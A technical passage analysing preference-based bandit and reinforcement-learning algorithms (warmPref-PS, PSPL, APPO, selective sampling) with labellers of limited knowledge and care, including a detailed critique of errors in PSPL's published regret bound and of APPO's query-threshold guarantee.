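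Other tests varied the number of features and the correlation between options. Average regret was 58 to 64 for plain posterior sampling and 33 to 35 for warmPref-PS, about 45% less. These tests apparently used ten options and 100 rounds. With those settings, the theorem for the case without stored data gives a regret bound of 48. Plain posterior sampling exceeded that bound, which is consistent with the theorem's constant being too small for normal rewards.

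These results are averages over five runs, except for a separate test in which the learner could request new comparisons. In the main tests, the labeller had $\lambda = 100$ and so knew $\theta$ almost perfectly, and the learner was given the correct $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Two of the three baselines never saw the stored data, so much of the advantage may come from having extra information. A more informative baseline would have used the same comparisons but assumed a perfectly knowledgeable labeller.

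The experiments with demonstrations came closer to such a test. Hao and colleagues gave one learner the scores that the expert's chosen options had received, but had it ignore what the choices implied about the expert's knowledge. Over 1,000 rounds and 100 runs, with ten demonstrations, this learner did only marginally better than one with no stored data. A learner that also modelled the expert's choices had much lower regret, and its advantage was larger when the expert was more careful and knowledgeable. This suggests that modelling the source of old data matters, but the expert here picked from every option, and such choices contain far more information than the winner of a random pair.

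## Finding the best policy with a labeller of limited competence

Many systems act in several steps and never receive a numerical score. For instance, a user may judge a whole conversation with an assistant without rating each reply. Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) designed posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL) for this setting. The learner starts from stored comparisons of trajectories, asks the labeller for more, and then recommends one policy. The proof of the regret bound published with PSPL fails at several steps, and the bound is false in some very small problems, but the procedure does not depend on it.

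### How PSPL works

The learner is uncertain about the reward vector $\theta$ and about the dynamics, which are the probabilities of reaching each state after each action. A trajectory's feature vector is the sum of the feature vectors of its $H$ steps, and the trajectory's value is the inner product of that sum with $\theta$. The labeller follows the two-parameter model, with knowledgeability $\lambda$ and care $\beta$.

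1. The learner starts with a normal prior over $\theta$ and a Dirichlet prior over the dynamics, and updates both on $N$ stored comparisons.
2. In each episode it draws two complete models from its posterior, each with its own reward vector and transition probabilities.
3. It computes the best policy under each model and runs both policies once.
4. The labeller picks the better trajectory, and the learner updates its beliefs.
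5. After $T$ episodes, the learner recommends the policy that is best under the most probable parameters.

A Dirichlet prior works like a set of counts. Suppose an assistant asks the user a clarifying question, and the user either replies or leaves. If the prior gives each outcome a count of 1, and the stored conversations contain three replies and one departure, the counts become 4 and 2, so the estimated probability of a reply is 4/6. Losing trajectories are as useful as winning ones for this estimate, and the labeller's competence doesn't affect it. The learner uses the comparisons themselves only to learn about rewards.

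Steps 2 to 4 match Dueling Posterior Sampling. PSPL adds the stored data, the model of the labeller and the final recommendation.

Agnihotri and colleagues measure simple regret because a developer who fine-tunes a model usually cares about the version they release, and bad trajectories during training don't harm users. They also note that developers typically collect preferences in fixed batches, which leaves little room to question labellers during training. Simple regret doesn't penalize bad policies run before the final choice, so a learner can run a terrible one if the comparison is informative. PSPL makes little use of this freedom because its two draws select the same policy more and more often as its posterior narrows. Top-two Thompson sampling, which inspired PSPL, avoids this by redrawing the second option until it differs from the first.

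### The published bound

Lemma 4.3 in the paper bounds the probability that the labeller picks the worse trajectory of a stored pair. Let $B$ bound the sum of the absolute values of a trajectory's features, and let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest gap in a stored pair. The lemma's bound is

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta B c}{\lambda} - \beta\Delta_{\min}\right) + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt{d}\,N)}.$$

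Theorem 4.4 then states that, with probability at least $1 - 3\delta_1$, the simple regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3\ln(2T|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta_1)}{2T(1+L) - L}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H}{\delta_1},$$

where

$$\delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}.$$

Up to logarithms, the regret bound has order $\sqrt{\delta_2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3/T}$, where $\delta_2$ is meant to bound the probability that an estimate made from the stored data alone gets the best policy wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that regret falls exponentially as the stored data grow and the labeller approaches an expert, and that PSPL identifies the best policy with probability at least $1 - 3\delta_1$ when $T$ is large.

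For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and $\delta_1 = 0.05$, the bound is $84\sqrt{\delta_2}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so no policy can lose more than 10. The theorem is therefore useful here only if $\delta_2$ is below about 0.014, and the reliability of its guarantee depends almost entirely on whether $\delta_2$ is right.

### The sign of the knowledge term

The proof of Lemma 4.3 starts well. Let $z$ be the better trajectory's feature vector minus the worse one's. The labeller errs with probability $\sigma(-\beta\,\vartheta \cdot z)$, and their judged difference $\vartheta \cdot z$ is the true gap plus $(\vartheta - \theta) \cdot z$. With probability at least $1 - 1/N$, no coordinate of $\vartheta$ is wrong by more than $c/\lambda$, so the judged difference is at least $\Delta_{\min} - Bc/\lambda$. The error probability is then at most

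$$\sigma\left(\frac{\beta B c}{\lambda} - \beta\Delta_{\min}\right) \le \exp\left(\frac{\beta B c}{\lambda} - \beta\Delta_{\min}\right).$$

The term for limited knowledge correctly has a plus sign, because ignorance makes errors more likely, but it has a minus sign in the next line of the published proof. The table shows the effect for $B = 1$, $d = 4$, $N = 1{,}000$, $\Delta_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$. The last column gives the actual error rate for a pair with a gap of 0.1 whose feature vectors differ by 1 in a single coordinate.

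| $\lambda$ | Published $\gamma$ | Re-derived $\gamma$ | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.001 | above 1 | 0.35 |

According to the published formula, the labeller who knows least makes the fewest mistakes. The error rates it gives for $\lambda = 50$ and $\lambda = 5$ are below the actual ones, so the lemma is false as well as badly derived. It is still false under the paper's unusual definition of an error, which counts only answers that contradict the labeller's own ranking, because the error rate at $\lambda = 5$ is then still about 20%.

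The paper's condition on how careful the labeller must be comes from the formula with the incorrect minus sign, so the error affects more than one line. An earlier preprint has the same formula, but the corresponding term in the paper's appendix on single-step problems has the correct sign.

With the sign corrected, the bound is useful only if $\lambda$ exceeds $Bc/\Delta_{\min}$, which is about 41 in the example. Below that level, more care makes the bound worse. The proof also bounds the difference between two feature vectors by $B$, although two vectors of size $B$ can differ by $2B$. Correcting this doubles the required $\lambda$ to 81, so the bound for the labeller with $\lambda = 50$ becomes useless too.

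A simpler argument gives a better result. Either the labeller's judged difference is less than half the true gap, or it is at least half and the labeller slips. For a pair with gap $\Delta$, this gives

$$P(\text{error}) \le \Phi\left(-\frac{\lambda\Delta}{2|z|}\right) + \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}\right).$$

The bound falls as either knowledge or care increases, and it doesn't contain $N$ or $d$. In the table's example, the bound is 0.38 for $\lambda = 50$ and 0.78 for $\lambda = 5$. These values are loose but valid, and they are in the right order.

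### From labels to a failure probability

With the published $\gamma$ of 0.16, the formula for $\delta_2$ gives about $10^{-63}$, so the regret bound after 1,000 episodes is around $10^{-30}$. With the re-derived value of 0.83, $\delta_2$ is 0.30 and the regret bound is 46, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The formula for $\delta_2$ is also wrong for every labeller, so correcting $\gamma$ isn't enough.

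A labeller who tosses a coin has an error probability of 1/2. The derivation of $\delta_2$ needs only an upper bound on this probability, so it should also work for $\gamma = 1/2$. With 1,000 stored comparisons, $\delta_2$ would then be about 3 in 100 trillion, which implies that a thousand coin tosses would identify the best policy almost with certainty.

The derivation uses an estimator that counts, for each state and step, how often each action appears in winning trajectories and subtracts how often it appears in losing ones. It then adds these net counts over all actions. If the total is at least $(1-\gamma)N/2$, it chooses the action with the highest net count. Otherwise it treats the state as one that the best policy never visits, and picks at random among the actions whose net count is zero or negative.

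Suppose there is only one state and one step, and a perfect labeller compares drafts A and C a thousand times. A wins every time, so its net count is 1,000 and C's is −1,000. The total is 0, which is below the threshold, so the estimator ignores A and chooses C. It always makes this mistake, although the formula gives $\delta_2$ as about $10^{-108}$. The total is also 0 at the first step of any longer problem with a fixed starting state, because both trajectories in every pair begin there.

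The proof misses this because it treats a state's wins and losses as independent binomial counts, each with $N$ trials. It then bounds the probabilities that the same binomial count falls below and above a threshold. These probabilities must add up to almost 1, but the proof bounds both by $e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}$. Hoeffding's inequality gives $e^{-N(1-3\gamma)^2/4}$ for the lower tail, and only if $\gamma$ is below 1/3. Even the labeller with perfect knowledge fails this condition in the table, with a $\gamma$ of 0.37. The last term of $\delta_2$ needs a similar correction, from $(1-\gamma)^3$ to $(1-\gamma)(1-2\gamma)^2$, which correctly becomes zero when the labeller answers at random.

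Using $N$ trials for every state also ignores coverage, meaning how often the stored trajectories visit each state. Suppose reaching a valuable state takes ten correct choices in a row between two actions, and the stored trajectories choose at random. Only one trajectory in 1,024 reaches the state, so 1,000 comparisons of two trajectories each contain about two visits to it. $\delta_2$ does not account for this. It also lacks a factor for the number of states and steps, although a mistake in any of them can spoil the policy. That factor is 100 in the example with 10 states and 10 steps, and it would matter little if the exponents were right.

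Good coverage wouldn't fix the estimator either. Suppose an assistant can answer at once, which is worth 0.7, or ask a clarifying question and then choose among three follow-ups, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The best policy asks the question and picks the good follow-up. But if the follow-ups in the stored conversations were chosen at random, a perfect labeller will prefer the immediate answer in two-thirds of the comparisons. The estimator counts these wins, so it ranks answering at once higher, no matter how many comparisons it has. PSPL doesn't have this problem, because it fits rewards to the comparisons and then plans ahead.

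### From a wrong policy to regret

The last part of the proof starts soundly, with a standard fact about posterior sampling that Feng and Fu also use: on average, the value that a drawn model predicts for its own best policy equals the best achievable value. Simple regret therefore comes only from overestimating the drawn policy in cases where it isn't the best one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most

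$$\sqrt{P(\text{drawn policy is not the best})} \times \sqrt{E\left[(\text{predicted value} - \text{true value})^2\right]}.$$

The first factor gives the $\sqrt{\delta_2}$. For the second, the proof splits the prediction error into $H$ steps. At each step, the prediction can be wrong because the model has the wrong reward or the wrong transition probabilities. Agnihotri and colleagues bound only the transition error and omit the reward error, which the labeller's answers are meant to reduce. The proof cites *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019), which keeps a separate reward term in a similar calculation, even though its learner observes rewards directly.

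When there is only one step, all the uncertainty is about rewards, and the published argument would make the second factor zero before anyone had answered a question. The paper nevertheless gives a bound of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|/T}$ for this case, which is the general formula with one state and one step, but this bound is false. For example, two options might differ in reward by 0.1, and the labeller might know $\theta$ but have $\beta = 0.01$. After 10,000 stored answers and 100,000 live ones, the theorem's bound is 0.026 for $\delta_1 = 0.05$. A learner that used all these answers to compare the two options would still choose the wrong one about 43% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.043. Learning from a less careful labeller should take more live episodes, but $\beta$ enters the bound only through $\delta_2$.

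The proof also needs to know how often the learner has visited each state-action pair. Let $w_e(s,a)$ be the expected number of visits to a pair in episode $e$. Agnihotri and colleagues assert, again citing Zanette and Brunskill, that with high probability every pair in every episode satisfies

$$\tfrac14\,w_e(s,a) \ge H\ln\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H}{\delta_1} + H.$$

An episode has only $H$ steps, so $w_e(s,a)$ can't exceed $H$, but the inequality requires it to exceed $4H$. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\delta_1 = 0.05$, each of the 50 state-action pairs would need about 408 visits per episode, while the average under any policy is 0.2. A similar condition on total visits over many episodes could hold, but only for pairs that the learner has explored well.

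The order of the bound is plausible for the part of the problem that involves transition probabilities. If the learner visited all pairs equally often, the same calculation would give a prediction error of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3/T}$ from this part. A complete theorem would need to prove or assume such coverage and include a separate reward term that depends on $\beta$ and the response slope.

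### What a designer can still rely on

PSPL remains a well-defined Bayesian procedure, and two results about its posterior are correct. On average, the probability that a drawn policy isn't the best one never rises as more data arrive. A draw is also wrong at most twice as often as the most accurate estimate from the same data. If someone proves that an estimator fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the simple regret of a drawn policy is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$. This bound needs neither the visit condition nor the second factor, but it does need an estimator with a valid bound on its failure probability, which is still missing.

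That probability can't generally fall to zero when the same labeller, with limited knowledge, gives both the stored and the live answers. In the earlier two-option example with a gap of 0.1 and $\lambda = 10$, the labeller's final verdict is wrong 16% of the time. This contradicts the claim that PSPL identifies the best policy with probability at least $1 - 3\delta_1$ when $T$ is large, because $\delta_1$ can be 0.01, which would require a probability of at least 97%.

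The learner can estimate its own simple regret by drawing many models from its posterior, calculating how much the recommended policy would lose under each one, and averaging the results. In the earlier update by hand, the three reward vectors had probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 after one answer. Recommending draft A loses nothing under the first two vectors and 0.8 under the third, so the estimated simple regret is 0.16. The estimate is reliable only if the prior, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are, but it accounts for coverage automatically, because states that the data don't cover remain uncertain.

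The same calculation can improve the final recommendation. The policy that is best under the most probable parameters isn't always the most promising one. If the vectors (4, 2), (6, 1) and (2, 4) had probabilities of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.36, B would be the best draft under the most probable vector, although A would be the best draft with probability 0.64. Choosing the policy with the highest average value over the posterior avoids this. It also removes a mismatch in the paper, where the algorithm recommends a policy based on the most probable parameters but the proof concerns a randomly drawn one.

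In May 2026, Agnihotri and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. The proceedings page lists no correction.

### The bootstrapped version

Exact posterior draws are impractical, so the experiments use a bootstrapped version. As in warmPref-PS, the learner estimates $\theta$ and the labeller's $\vartheta$ together by minimising a loss, which it perturbs to imitate a posterior draw. The loss now includes the live comparisons and the observed transitions, but no scores. For each draw, the learner keeps each live episode with probability 0.75 and each stored comparison with probability 0.6, and randomly shifts the prior terms. Agnihotri and colleagues chose these probabilities because they gave the best performance. The learner does this twice per episode to obtain two policies.

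Without scores, the only link between the data and $\theta$ is the term $\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}|\theta - \vartheta|^2$. If the prior for $\theta$ has mean zero and the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, minimising the unperturbed loss gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + 1/s^2}\,\hat\vartheta.$$

The estimated reward vector is then a scaled-down copy of the labeller's and ranks the policies in the same order. Knowing $\lambda$ still affects how strongly the learner regularises $\hat\vartheta$ and how much its draws vary, but the learner can't use it to find the direction in which the labeller is wrong. With several labellers, the loss has a separate $\vartheta$ for each, and $\lambda$ is more useful because it determines how much weight each labeller's opinion gets.

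The bootstrapped version recommends the policy from one more perturbed draw, which adds avoidable randomness. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, an exact draw would recommend B one time in five, and the expected simple regret would rise from 0.16 to 0.22.

### Results on RiverSwim and MountainCar

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the bootstrapped version with simulated labellers on RiverSwim and MountainCar, the navigation and hill-climbing problems used to test Dueling Posterior Sampling. They averaged five independent runs per setting. The baselines were Dueling Posterior Sampling, initialised with the same stored data, and LPbRL, an optimistic method with a logistic response curve. LPbRL received no stored data because its original description includes no method for using it.

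In the reported experiments, PSPL had lower simple and cumulative regret than both baselines. The main MountainCar comparison used 1,000 stored comparisons, $\lambda = 50$ and $\beta = 10$. In both environments, regret fell substantially as $\lambda$, $\beta$ or $N$ increased. More stored data helped even when the labeller was only moderately careful, with $\beta = 5$. These trends match the labeller model's predictions but contradict the published $\gamma$, which improves as $\lambda$ falls.

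The comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is more informative, since both methods had the stored data and compare two sampled policies. But in these tests PSPL was given the labeller's true $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and used the same response curve that generated the answers. The result therefore supports modelling the labeller when the model is right. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from $\lambda$, because no baseline used the same logistic model while assuming the labeller had perfect knowledge.

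Another test compared PSPL with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. DPO and IPO fitted small neural networks to the stored comparisons alone, and PSPL did better than both after its live episodes. Agnihotri and colleagues take this as evidence that live fine-tuning is necessary for finding the best policy. But PSPL also received more labels and planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing questions actively. A fairer baseline would have received the same number of additional comparisons on randomly chosen trajectories.

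### Results on image generation

The third experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of over 500,000 human choices between two generated images, covering about 35,000 prompts. The image generator starts from random noise and gradually removes it, so Agnihotri and colleagues treated each image as a trajectory of 50 denoising steps. The state is the prompt and the partly denoised image, and the action is the noise that the policy predicts. The researchers used 50,000 human comparisons as stored data and compressed the images to 128 by 128 pixels.

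Each step has three features: how well the final image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise, and the fraction of steps completed. The third feature can't affect any comparison, because it always sums to 25.5 over a trajectory's 50 steps and so cancels when the labeller compares two images. The linear reward model therefore has only two useful features for representing human taste.

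People supplied the stored labels, but the live labels came from a weighted sum of two automatic scores, 70% from a model of human image preferences and 30% from a model of aesthetic quality. This sum acted as a perfectly careful and knowledgeable labeller. Simple regret couldn't be measured because nobody knows the best possible image for a prompt, so the experiment instead measured the average reward of ten images from the final policy, using the same weighted sum.

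According to the paper, PSPL outperformed existing baselines here too. Training took an average of 3.73 hours over five runs, compared with 3.52 for Dueling Posterior Sampling, so the extra modelling added about 6%. The experiment suggests that the method can be applied to a large generative model. It provides almost no evidence about live labellers of limited competence, because the live labeller made no errors and was also used to evaluate the result. The experiment also ran 100,000 episodes for each cluster of similar prompts, with one comparison per episode. An automatic scorer can make that many comparisons, but with a team of people the learner would have to choose which comparisons are worth requesting.

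## Setting a threshold for when to ask

A learner that requests a comparison in every round uses many labels on questions whose answers it can already predict. Ji and colleagues' algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), avoids this by sending a pair to the labeller only if the uncertainty $u(z)$ of the pair's feature difference exceeds the query threshold $\Gamma$. Otherwise the learner acts on its current estimate. Regret and query count then both stay below fixed limits, however long the learner runs. The argument for this is short and, with one correction, sound. But it requires such a low threshold that the theorem may guarantee no saving in labels until tens of millions of rounds have passed.

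### The algorithm in order

In the version that Ji and colleagues published in September 2025, each round runs as follows.

1. The learner fits $\hat\theta$ to the answers it has collected so far.
2. It draws a rival $x_2$ uniformly at random from the $K$ drafts.
3. It gives every draft $x$ the optimistic score $\hat\theta \cdot (x - x_2) + \rho\,u(x - x_2)$, capped at 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1, and selects the draft $x_1$ with the highest score.
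4. If $u(x_1 - x_2) \le \Gamma$, it delivers $x_1$ without asking and learns nothing from the round.
5. If $u(x_1 - x_2) > \Gamma$, it replaces $x_1$ with a draft drawn from a separate policy, delivers that draft, and asks the labeller to compare it with the rival. It adds the answer to its data. It then multiplies each draft's probability under the policy by the exponential of a small constant times the draft's optimistic score, and rescales.

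The policy starts out uniform and moves towards drafts with high optimistic scores, imitating how developers train language models by reinforcement learning. The learner can use a random rival only because this version of regret ignores the rival's value.

The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that feature vectors and $\theta$ have bounded length, and that the response curve has a known minimum slope $\kappa$. Contexts are independent draws from one distribution. There is also a smallest gap $\Delta > 0$, meaning that in every context each draft is either exactly as good as the best one or worse by at least $\Delta$. If the learner knows $\Delta$ and sets $\Gamma$ to order $\Delta/\sqrt d$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

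$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{queries} = \tilde O\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

Neither bound depends on $T$. With $\Gamma = 0$ the learner asks in every round and has the usual regret of order $d\sqrt T$.

### Capping the number of questions

As shown earlier, the elliptical potential lemma limits the number $n$ of queries about pairs with uncertainty above $\Gamma$:

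$$n\,\Gamma^2 \le 2d\ln\left(1 + \tfrac{n}{d}\right).$$

For $d = 10$, a threshold of 0.2 allows about 2,800 queries, 0.1 allows about 14,600, and 0.05 allows about 71,000. Halving the threshold multiplies the cap by roughly five, slightly more than the factor of four from $\Gamma^2$, because the logarithm grows too.

The cap is loose in simple cases. Suppose the feature differences have length 1 and lie along ten perpendicular directions. The uncertainty in each direction falls to 0.1 after 99 questions, so with a threshold of 0.1 the learner asks 990 questions in total. With a threshold of 0.2 it asks 240. The cap is higher because the lemma must also hold for less convenient sequences, in which each new pair mixes the old directions in a slightly different way.

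This count requires the learner to query the pair it has just tested, but APPO doesn't always do so. It tests $x_1$ against the rival, then redraws $x_1$ from the policy before querying. The redrawn draft may be one the learner already has a good estimate of, or even the rival itself, which happens with probability $1/K$ while the policy is uniform. In that last case the query reduces no uncertainty. The argument above therefore doesn't cover the published algorithm. The simplest repair is to skip the redraw and query the tested pair, which also makes the separate policy unnecessary. The rest of the derivation assumes this repair and no longer needs the contexts to be independent draws.

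### Why silent rounds can be free of regret

Let $x^*$ be the best draft in a round where the learner doesn't ask. If $\theta$ lies in the confidence ellipsoid, then

$$\theta \cdot (x^* - x_2) \;\le\; \hat\theta \cdot (x^* - x_2) + \rho\,u(x^* - x_2) \;\le\; \hat\theta \cdot (x_1 - x_2) + \rho\,u(x_1 - x_2) \;\le\; \theta \cdot (x_1 - x_2) + 2\rho\,u(x_1 - x_2).$$

The outer steps use the ellipsoid's bound on the error of an estimated difference. The middle step holds because $x_1$ has the highest optimistic score. The cap at 1 doesn't affect the conclusion. Since $u(x_1 - x_2)$ is at most $\Gamma$, the delivered draft is worse than the best one by at most $2\rho\Gamma$. But a draft that isn't the best is worse by at least $\Delta$, so the loss is zero if $2\rho\Gamma < \Delta$.

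Testing one pair is enough to check all $K$ drafts, because any draft that could plausibly be much better than $x_1$ would have had a higher optimistic score and would itself have been tested.

The factor of 2 comes from optimism. The estimated difference for the tested pair is wrong by at most $\rho\Gamma$, and the bonus that helped select $x_1$ can add up to another $\rho\Gamma$. With only two drafts, a learner that tests the pair and delivers the draft with the higher estimate loses at most $\rho\Gamma$, so a threshold below $\Delta/\rho$ is low enough.

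In silent rounds, the learner can deliver the draft with the highest estimated value instead of the optimistic choice without weakening the bound. That draft's estimate is at least as high as $x_1$'s and its optimistic score is no higher, so its uncertainty relative to the rival is also at most $\Gamma$, and its loss is again at most $2\rho\Gamma$. Delivering this draft seems preferable in practice, because an optimistic choice makes sense when the learner is about to receive an answer, but in a silent round it risks a worse draft without providing any new information.

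All the regret therefore arises in the rounds with questions. In each of these the loss is at most $2\rho\,u(x_1 - x_2)$, so the argument behind the $d\sqrt T$ bound, with $n$ in place of $T$, limits the total to $2\rho\sqrt{2dn\ln(1 + n/d)}$. Setting $\Gamma$ just below $\Delta/(2\rho)$ gives

$$n \le \frac{8\rho^2 d \ln(1 + n/d)}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \text{regret} \le \frac{8\rho^2 d \ln(1 + n/d)}{\Delta}.$$

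The squared radius $\rho^2$ has order $d/\kappa^2$ up to logarithms. This confirms the published orders, which omit the factor of $1/\kappa^2$ in both bounds. That factor is about 90 if score differences can reach 2, and about 22,600 if they can reach 5.

### The threshold that the guarantee needs

In a mild case with $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.2 and score differences of at most 1, $\kappa$ is 0.197. The condition on $\Gamma$ depends on $\rho$, which grows slowly with $n$, so the two have to be solved together. This gives a radius of 37, a threshold of 0.0027, a cap of 42 million queries and a regret bound of 8.4 million. The expression $d^2/\Delta^2$ alone would give 2,500 queries. The theorem doesn't rule out a question in every one of the first 42 million rounds. Even with a gap of 1, the largest that this example allows, the cap is about a million.

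A threshold of 0.1 limits the queries to 14,600, but the bound on regret in silent rounds, $2\rho\Gamma$, is then 5.5, which is vacuous because no draft can lose more than 1. No threshold in this example gives both a labelling budget in the tens of thousands and a useful bound on regret.

The radius in the guarantee, $37u(z)$, is much larger than the typical error. Near a tie, an estimated difference has a standard deviation of about $2u(z)$, so two standard deviations are about $4u(z)$. The radius is larger because it covers every pair at every time and assumes the flattest slope for every answer. A designer may reasonably choose $\Gamma$ by experiment instead, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

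### Thresholds that are too high or too low

Drafts A and B from the running example, worth 1.8 and 1.6, are enough to show the two possible mistakes. Their feature vectors differ by (0.2, −0.3), so the pair's uncertainty starts at 0.36. The labeller knows $\theta$ and has care 1. In silent rounds, the learner delivers the draft with the higher estimate.

| Threshold $\Gamma$ | Questions asked | Chance of settling on B | Expected loss over the next 10,000 rounds |
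|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.345 | 1 | 45% | 900 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 17% | 330 |
| 0.05 | 393 | 2.4% | 47 |
| 0.02 | 2,493 | under 1 in a million | about 0 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the learner never asks and has to guess. At 0.345, it asks once and treats the noisy answer as final. If the labeller names B by mistake, the learner delivers B to every later user who brings these two drafts. Seeing the same pair again doesn't correct the mistake, because the learner revises its estimate only after a question and no longer asks about this pair. Questions about other pairs still can. If a later user's drafts differ in an unfamiliar direction, the learner's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, so it asks, and the answers may also shift the weights that decide between A and B.

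At the other end of the table, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 takes 2,100 more questions and saves 47 units of value over 10,000 rounds. That is worthwhile only if asking a question reduces value by less than about 0.02 units. The guarantee requires far more questions, nearly all of which would confirm the learner's existing predictions. For two drafts, it requires $\rho\,u(z)$ below 0.2, which takes about 11 million questions by the earlier calculation and corresponds to a threshold of about 0.0003.

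Near-ties lower the required threshold further, because $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero gap in any context. If one user in a million brings two drafts that differ by 0.01, the learner has to set its threshold for that user, and the cap in the earlier example rises more than 400-fold. Ji and colleagues suggest counting drafts as equally good when people can't tell them apart. This is sensible, but it changes the theorem, because silent rounds may now lose up to 0.01 each, or 100 over 10,000 rounds, and this loss grows with $T$.

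Ji and colleagues also point out that the smallest gap between recorded rewards in Ultrafeedback-binarized, a dataset they use, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is 0.05 on the unit interval, which gives a cap of about 950 million queries in the earlier example. But that gap describes only the answers in one dataset, while the theorem's gap covers every draft that a model might offer for every prompt, and some of those will surely be closer in reward. They recommend trying several values of $\Delta$, since the learner does not know it in advance.

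### Careless and ignorant labellers

If the labeller has care $\beta$, the learner estimates $\beta\theta$ and has to resolve a gap of $\beta\Delta$, so the condition on the threshold becomes $2\rho\Gamma < \beta\Delta$. For small $\beta$, the labeller's answers stay on the steep part of the response curve, so $\kappa$ is close to 1/4 and $\rho$ changes little. The threshold then has to fall in proportion to $\beta$, and the query cap grows as $1/\beta^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

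| Care $\beta$ | Query cap for $d = 10$, $\Delta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 billion |
| 0.1 | 3.3 billion |
| 1 | 42 million |
| 2 | 48 million |
| 5 | 5.4 billion |

The cap rises again for very careful labellers only because the radius uses the flattest slope of the response curve for every pair. The learner actually needs fewer answers from these labellers to tell which draft is better.

With a fixed threshold, the labeller's care has no such effect on the number of questions, because the uncertainty $u(z)$ depends only on which pairs the learner has asked about, not on the labeller's replies. In the two-draft example with $\Gamma = 0.05$, the learner asks 393 questions whether the labeller is attentive or answering at random. It settles on the wrong draft 2.4% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 42% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50% at $\beta = 0$. If the labeller is as careful as the designer assumed,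 a small $u(z)$ means the learner has asked enough about a direction. The designer therefore needs at least a lower bound on the labeller's care before choosing $\Gamma$.

The labeller's limited knowledge is a separate problem that no threshold can solve. The ellipsoid shrinks around the labeller's $\beta\vartheta$, so the argument about silent rounds concerns value as measured by $\vartheta$. The earlier labeller with $\vartheta$ = (3.5, 2.9) prefers B to A, so with a suitably low threshold the learner delivers B in every silent round. Its regret in those rounds is zero as measured by this labeller's $\vartheta$, but 0.2 per round in true value. Lowering the threshold only makes the learner more certain of B. The relevant gap for setting $\Gamma$ is also the labeller's, which is 0.17 here and can be much smaller than the true gap.

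The true loss in a silent round has two parts. The first, which asking questions can reduce, is at most $2\rho\Gamma/\beta$. The second comes from the labeller's limited knowledge and, by the earlier bound, can average up to 0.21 for ten drafts with $\lambda = 10$ and feature differences of length at most 1. Once the first part is well below that level, a designer probably gains more by recruiting another labeller than by lowering the threshold.

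### Selective sampling, the older form of the rule

The idea of asking only when in doubt is much older than its use with language models. In selective sampling, a learner sees a stream of examples, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and then decides whether to request the correct label. Wrong predictions count as mistakes whether or not it makes the request. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) traces the setting to work by Cohn and colleagues in 1990. Its motivating example is a search engine, which can't have people check every match between a query and a web page. A comparison fits this setting if the example is the feature difference $z$ and the label is whether the labeller prefers the first option.

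Progress came largely from proving bounds on both mistakes and labels. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues made no assumptions about how examples or labels arise, and could not bound the number of labels. Later papers assumed that the labeller says yes with probability $(1 + \theta \cdot z)/2$, where $\theta$ is a fixed but unknown weight vector. Under that model, Strehl and Littman obtained a query bound of order $d^3/\epsilon^4$ in 2008, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the estimated margin. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues in 2009, and Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi in 2011, let the designer choose an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. The number of queries then has order $d\,T^a\ln T$, and the regret bound contains a term $T^{1-a}/\epsilon$, so requesting more labels lowers that part of the bound.

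Dekel and colleagues removed this tuning parameter. Their learner asks whenever

$$|\hat\theta \cdot z| \le \rho\,u(z),$$

which means that the estimated difference is small enough for its sign to be in doubt. (Their $\rho$ is a radius suited to the straight-line response curve, so it has no factor of $1/\kappa$.) If $T_\epsilon$ is the number of rounds in which the true difference is at most $\epsilon$, then with high probability and for every $\epsilon > 0$

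$$\text{regret} \le \epsilon T_\epsilon + O\left(\frac{d\ln T + \ln(T/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right), \qquad \text{queries} \le T_\epsilon + O\left(\frac{d^2\ln^2(T/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The bounds hold even if an adversary picks each example after seeing the learner's earlier behaviour. They also handle near-ties better than bounds that depend on a minimum gap, because one near-tie adds at most 1 to $T_\epsilon$ and doesn't change the rest of the bound. Their constants are no better than APPO's, though. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and every difference above 0.2, the query cap computed from the proof's constants falls below the number of rounds only after about 31 million rounds.

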